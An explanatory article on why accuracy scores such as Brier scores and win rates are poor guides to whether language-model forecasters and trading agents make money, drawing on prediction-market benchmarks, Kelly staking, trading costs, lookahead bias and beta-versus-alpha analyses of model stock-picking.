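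The third label gives the model another way to be right without making money. Getting better at recognising quiet days increases its reward, but trading on those days can earn little.

This explanation is consistent with the arithmetic, but bad luck may also account for part of the loss, because the test covered only one asset and a few large price moves can determine a total return.

### A better Brier score can also lose money

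Scoring probabilities instead of labels doesn't remove the problem. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which describes the Prophet Arena benchmark, gives an example. An event has a true chance of 60%, and a contract on it costs 50 cents. One forecaster gives it a 45% chance and another gives it 90%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.2625 and 0.33, so the first forecaster is more accurate. But the first forecaster buys "no" contracts and loses an average of 10 cents on each, while the second buys "yes" contracts and gains an average of 10 cents.

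The Brier score depends on how far a forecast is from the truth, while the direction of a bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. The 90% forecast is much too high, but it is on the same side of the 50% price as the truth.

Neither forecaster is as accurate as the market, whose price of 50 cents has an expected Brier score of 0.25. On a single yes-or-no question, a forecaster with a better expected score than the market will always choose the profitable side. Their forecast is closer than the price to the true probability, so the forecast and the true probability must be both above the price or both below it.

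Over many questions, however, a forecaster can have a better Brier score than the market and still lose money. Suppose eleven contracts cost 50 cents each. The first has a true chance of 90%, and the forecaster says 90%. The other ten each have a true chance of 45%, and the forecaster says 51%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.236, better than the market's 0.250. But someone who follows the forecasts and buys one "yes" contract on every question will, on average, gain 40 cents on the first and lose 5 cents on each of the others, for a total loss of 10 cents.

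GPT-5 had a similar result in Prophet Arena. Its Brier score was 0.184, slightly better than the market's 0.187, but it got back only 94.3 cents for every dollar it bet. The benchmark bet $1 on whichever side of each market had the higher expected return under GPT-5's forecast, so it bet as much on an edge of one percentage point as on an edge of 40. The 95% interval for GPT-5's return runs from about 90 to 99 cents, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the loss.

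### Profit as a score gap plus a divergence

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) works out how accuracy and profit are related. Several of the researchers had also worked on Prophet Arena.

For a yes-or-no contract, let p be the forecaster's probability, q the price, and x the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose the forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts, so that the bet grows in proportion to the edge. A negative number means buying that many "no" contracts at a price of 1 − q. Before costs, the profit is

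2(p − q)(x − q) = [(q − x)² − (p − x)²] + (p − q)².

The right-hand side expands to 2q² − 2pq + 2px − 2qx, which equals the left-hand side. The part in square brackets is the score gap, which is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's. The last term is the divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the price.

In a real market, a large order uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price against the buyer. Traders call this extra cost slippage. The full result is therefore

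profit = score gap + divergence − slippage.

Gu and colleagues prove a version of this for every strictly proper score, each with its own rule for sizing bets and its own measure of divergence. They deal separately with the spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell. A forecaster whose probability falls inside the spread doesn't trade.

Here is the formula applied to the example with a true chance of 60% and a price of 50 cents:

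| Forecast | Bet | Expected score gap | Divergence | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.1 "no" contracts | −0.0125 | 0.0025 | −$0.01 |
| 90% | 0.8 "yes" contracts | −0.08 | 0.16 | $0.08 |

The 90% forecast has the worse score gap, but its divergence more than makes up for it.

Forecasters can't earn money just by disagreeing with the market. If the price equals the true chance, the expected score gap is −(p − q)², where p and q are the forecast and the price. This cancels the divergence, so the expected profit is zero. Forecasters profit only if their large departures from the price tend to be in the right direction.

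A forecaster who beats the market's expected score is guaranteed a positive expected profit if slippage is no larger than the divergence and the size of each bet follows the rule. With the eleven contracts, a forecaster following the rule buys 0.8 of the first and 0.02 of each of the others. The expected gain is 32 cents on the first and the expected loss is 1 cent on the other ten combined, whereas buying one of each has an expected loss of 10 cents. Gu and colleagues also prove that essentially no other way of sizing bets has this guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover how large the expected profit is or how much the bettor might lose along the way.

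### Profits from 94,453 forecasts

Gu and colleagues applied the rule to 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket. The simulation used separate buying and selling prices but assumed no slippage. These are the results for five of the best forecasters, as percentages of the money staked:

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
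| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 |

Most of the 18 models lost money. GPT-5.5 with prompt B made money even though it was less accurate than the market, because its largest disagreements with the price were right often enough. The 95% interval for its ROI runs from 2% to 33%. With prompt C, the interval includes zero.

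The first three models' ROIs are high considering how narrowly their scores beat the market's. Gemini's average score was only 0.0076 better. The rule stakes almost nothing when a model nearly agrees with the price, so most of the money was bet on larger disagreements.

Forecasters with the same Brier score can also earn very different returns. Gu and colleagues simulated four kinds of forecaster on 27,516 real markets and gave all four the same score, slightly worse than the market's. Their ROI ranged from −30% to −77%. The forecaster that lost the most made 85% of its forecasts within 15 points of the market price. Small disagreements with the price barely affect the Brier score, so this forecaster had to choose the wrong side very often to score as badly as the others.

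### Twenty-six days with $200

Gu and colleagues then gave $200 of real money to Gemini 3 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. The model updated its forecasts every two hours, and the program adjusted its positions as forecasts and prices changed. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets and won 50.9% of its bets. The account grew to $360.67, a return of 80%.

Judged by its win rate alone, the model looks no better than a coin toss. But the return is also a poor guide to its skill, because it falls to 24% without the three best and three worst trades. The return is also calculated on the starting $200, which the program reused many times, so it probably earned much less per dollar staked.

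The trial shows that the method can remain profitable after real spreads and fees, which came to $26.31. But the trial is far too small to establish that the model has a lasting advantage, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Orders from a $200 account are also too small to show how much slippage a large trader would face. Nicole Kagan, one of the five authors, works at Kalshi Research, and Kalshi has an interest in evidence that good forecasters can make money on its exchange.

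### How much to stake

The best-known rule for sizing bets is older than prediction markets. In 1956 John Kelly worked out what share of a bankroll a bettor should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. If a bettor stakes a share f on a contract with price q, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f(1 − q)/q and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. When the chance of winning is p, the average logarithm of these factors is highest at

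f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

The forecaster from the opening example, who gives a 70% chance to a contract that costs 62 cents, should stake 0.08/0.38, or 21% of the bankroll. This is the best share only if 70% is the true chance. The next table shows how the bankroll changes over 50 such bets if the fraction of bets won equals the true chance. "Quarter Kelly" means staking a quarter of the recommended share.

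| | True chance 70% | True chance 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | +102% | −52% |
| Quarter Kelly | +35% | −4% |

If the market was right about the 62%, each bet has an expected profit of zero before fees, but a full Kelly bettor still typically loses half the bankroll. Recovering from a 50% loss takes a 100% gain, so large swings reduce the typical result even when the average stays the same. Quarter Kelly avoids most of that loss, but it also gives up much of the gain if the forecaster is right.

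For a Kelly bettor, calibration matters more than accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares two forecasters of an event that happens half the time, when "yes" and "no" each cost 50 cents. The first always says 0% or 100% and is almost always right. If it is wrong 1% of the time, its Brier score is 0.01. The second says 0% a quarter of the time and is always right when it does. Otherwise it says 67%, and the event happens in two thirds of those cases. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.167. A Kelly bettor who trusts the first forecaster stakes everything on each bet and has a 63% chance of going broke within 100 bets. One who trusts the second never goes broke and tends to get richer.

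With three or more outcomes, Kelly betting can lose money on average even if the forecaster has a better Brier score than the market. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the market gives three outcomes chances of 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%. The true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%, so the forecaster's Brier score is slightly better. Under Kelly's rule, the bettor divides each dollar among the outcomes in the same proportions as the forecast and gets back 72 cents on average. The rule based on the Brier score makes a profit, mainly by betting against the first outcome.

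Full Kelly betting was extremely unstable on the real forecasts. The published comparisons imply that it lost nearly the whole bankroll with four of the five models in the table of profits and gained more than 1,200% with the fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' average accuracy was far too similar to explain the difference.

### Choosing which forecasts to trade

A bettor also has to decide which forecasts to act on. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with an archive from Raven-Agent, a program they built to trade on Polymarket. Every rule worked with the same forecasts and prices:

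| Rule | Trades | Brier score of traded forecasts | ROI | 95% interval for ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | 0.329 | −10.7% | −24.7% to 3.2% |
| The same trades, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | 0.329 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 if the edge is above 5 points | 48 | 0.302 | −9.3% | −25.1% to 6.8% |
| $10 if the trade passes all of Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | 0.258 | −4.7% | −20.6% to 11.5% |
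| The same 42 trades, with quarter Kelly stakes | 42 | 0.258 | +15.9% | 3.8% to 30.0% |

The checks reject a trade if the price data are out of date, the model's confidence is low, few people are trading the contract, or the account already has too much money on the same event. As the checks became stricter, the Brier score of the traded forecasts improved from 0.329 to 0.258. The forecasts were the same, but the program left out more of the bad ones. A developer who reported only the 0.258 could give the impression that the forecaster had improved.

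Even a score of 0.258 is slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, although a record of bets tends to include many of a forecaster's mistakes.

Raising stakes in proportion to the edge was disastrous. Gu and colleagues recommend a similar rule, but their guarantee applies only to forecasters who beat the market, and these forecasts were poor. Their rule also makes the number of contracts proportional to the edge, whereas Wang and colleagues made the dollars staked proportional to it, which buys many more contracts when they are cheap.

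Kelly staking instead puts more money on higher-priced contracts when the edge is the same. For an edge of 10 points, the full Kelly rule stakes 12.5% of the bankroll on a 20-cent contract and 50% on an 80-cent one. Larger stakes on contracts that traded at prices that also implied a likely payout may be one reason why the same 42 trades turned from a loss into a profit.

One trade from the archive shows how heavily these rules rely on the forecaster's probability. In March 2026, the market price implied a 65% chance that crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month. Raven-Agent's forecast was 18%, partly because its notes mentioned only that oil was above $70. With "no" contracts at 34.6 cents, full Kelly would have staked 72% of the bankroll on this forecast, and quarter Kelly would have staked 18%.

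The positive return is weak evidence for the system. The developers tested their own program on 42 trades and valued the contracts that hadn't settled at current prices. The intervals treat the trades as independent, but the program often evaluated related contracts, such as several on the price of oil. Adding 90 trades from an earlier period gave an ROI of 5.9% at equal stakes, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%.

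### Win rates with real money

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. From February 9, the models also had money to trade on Polymarket. The win rates cover positions that the models held until the market settled, and the returns are changes in the value of each account:

| Model | Win rate, Kalshi | Return, Kalshi | Win rate, Polymarket | Return, Polymarket |
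|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 51.9% | −20.0% | 71.4% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | −20.5% | 43.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.0% | −25.9% | 33.3% | −2.68% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | −16.0% | 10.5% | −0.09% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | −30.5% | 14.3% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.4% | −30.8% | No trades | 0% |

Every model lost money on Kalshi, and GLM-4.7 lost the least despite winning less than a third of its settled positions. On Polymarket, GLM-4.7 won about one position in ten and almost broke even, while Grok 4.20 won 71.4% and lost more. Grok made only 18 trades there, so it must have won either 5 of 7 positions or 10 of 14.

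Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accurate first predictions contributed most to success. The Kalshi results give this some support. Apart from GLM-4.7, the models rank in the same order by win rate as by return, and the rank correlation across all six is about 0.7. On Polymarket, the correlation is about −0.5 across the five models that traded. With so few models, neither correlation is strong evidence.

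The win rates also leave out most of each model's positions, because the models closed 51–83% of them before settlement. GPT-5.2 won 48% of the positions it held to the end but only 21% of those it closed early. Weather markets made up 71–97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi, so the win rates mostly reflect how well the models forecast temperatures and snow.

The account returns don't show how much of its $10,000 each model put at risk. GLM-4.7's largest win on a settled Kalshi position was $18, which suggests that many of its bets were small. A model can lose less than a better forecaster because it bets less.

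The length of the test mattered too. Grok 4.20's account was up 15.5% on February 6, after 17 days of correct predictions about weather and financial markets. Five days later it fell 9% in a single session, when several related positions lost money at the same time. The account finished with a 20% loss, but a test that ended on February 6 would have shown a profit.

Wang and colleagues report similar results from PolyBench (2026), which combined market prices with records of the orders available at each price. Most of the models tested lost money under realistic trading conditions, even when they were confident in their probabilities.

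### When hit rates explain profit

Hit rates can be a good guide to profit if wins and losses have fairly constant sizes. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, analysed 2,627 positions taken by four trading agents between February and August 2026. Each agent set a stop, the price at which it would accept a loss, and a target, the price at which it would take a profit. The payoff ratio in this table is the average win divided by the average loss:

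| Agent | Hit rate | Payoff ratio | Break-even hit rate | Margin over break-even | Average profit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 55.1% | 1.17 | 46.1% | +9.0 points | +0.836% |
| Agent-4 | 50.8% | 1.08 | 48.0% | +2.7 points | +0.062% |
| Agent-3 | 42.7% | 1.40 | 41.7% | +1.0 points | +0.028% |
| Agent-1 | 42.5% | 1.24 | 44.6% | −2.1 points | −0.043% |

The agents rank in the same order by profit as by how far their hit rates were above break-even. Payoff ratio gives a different order, and the agent with the highest ratio came third in profit. Naja and colleagues conclude that agents made money mainly by winning more often than they needed to.

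Part of this result is true by definition. The average profit per trade equals

(average win + average loss) × (hit rate − break-even hit rate).

The margin is therefore positive for every profitable agent and negative for every unprofitable one, whatever caused the profit. It already includes the payoff ratio, which determines the break-even rate. The hit rate alone is much less helpful, because Agent-3 and Agent-1 had nearly the same hit rate but only Agent-3 made money.

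Changes over time provide better evidence. After removing differences between agents, Naja and colleagues found that monthly profit per trade had a correlation of 0.88 with the hit rate and 0.66 with the payoff ratio. The weekly correlations were 0.78 and 0.44. The stronger correlation with hit rate makes sense for agents with preset stops and targets, because those rules limit how much the size of a win or loss can vary. No such rules limit the size of Bitcoin's daily moves or the payoff from contracts bought at very different prices.

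Naja and colleagues work for Hygentra, which sells the agents. Only 18% of the positions used real orders, and the rest were simulated at live prices. Four agents are also too few to establish a general rule.

### Costs can turn many small wins into a loss

Profit is closer than a hit rate to what a trader cares about, but it can also mislead, partly because trading costs can hide a forecaster's skill. Hygentra's simulations charged a fee of 0.09% for opening and closing a position. Agent-1, which traded 1,507 times, far more than the other agents, lost 0.043% per trade after fees, so it was probably making about 0.05% per trade before them.

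A trader who takes profits quickly can have a high hit rate and still lose money because of fees. Suppose a trader gains 0.1% on 80% of trades and loses 0.1% on the rest. The average gain is 0.06%, so a fee of 0.09% per trade leaves an average loss of 0.03%. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, the models in early runs of a contest organised by the company Nof1 traded too often, and fees wiped out their many small gains.

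Any simulation meant to show whether a forecaster could make money must therefore include trading costs. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays Kalshi's order and trade records with fees included. In its early tests, frequent trading without a good strategy could do badly because of costs and contracts that settled against the trader, while a simple rule that accounted for fees stayed competitive when prices were volatile.

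### Profits from knowing the future

Simulations can also show profits that no trader could have earned. Jackson Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that bought a share after a headline about good results and bet against it after a headline about bad results. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the simulation used the closing price on the date of each headline. But many of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so nobody could have traded on them at those prices. When the simulation delayed the trades until the next morning, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

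Language models may also have memorized the outcomes they are asked to forecast. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, its answers were much less closely related to the actual moves. A test on old data could therefore reward a model for recalling past prices.

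To limit this, Wang's main test included runs that hid company names and dates. It also showed each headline only after publication and charged realistic trading costs.

### Market exposure and luck

An investor who holds shares in a rising market will make money without any skill at choosing them. A portfolio's beta is its sensitivity to the market. A portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to gain or lose half as much as the market. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market, and to styles such as growth shares, would have earned.

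Wang ran six models on three periods of the American stock market. This table compares their average returns in the runs with hidden names against an index fund that holds the S&P 500:

| Period | Index fund | Six models' average returns | Models that beat the fund | Money in shares on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, rising market | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 0 | 57% |
| 2022, falling market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 6 | 44% |
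| 2020, crash and recovery | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 1 | 49% |

Every model beat the market in 2022 and none did in 2026, so the result of a one-year benchmark would have depended on which year it covered. The models kept about half their money in cash, which helps when share prices fall and hurts when they rise. They also didn't time the market well. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February and only 14% at its low in March, so they missed much of the recovery.

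Exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and none of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. A simple trend-following rule earned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any of the models.

Wang also checked 9,101 individual decisions to buy or sell. A purchase counted as a success if the share did better than the index fund over the next five days, and a sale if it did worse. This comparison is useful because a rising market lifts both the fund and the share. The hit rate was 50%. For a stricter comparison, Wang replaced each share with a random one from the same industry on the same day. On average, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th for a model with no skill.

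Luck makes it hard to rank models by a single return. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best model's average return was 8.7 points higher than the worst model's. A contest that runs each model once could easily put two similar models in the wrong order.

Luck also makes it hard to rule out skill. The alpha of a typical run had a standard error of about 7.2 points a year, so a model would have needed an alpha of around 14% a year for one run to be distinguishable from luck. The average over all the runs is more precise. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This is good evidence that these six models had no large advantage in choosing shares, but most of them were small or mid-sized, and stronger models might do better.
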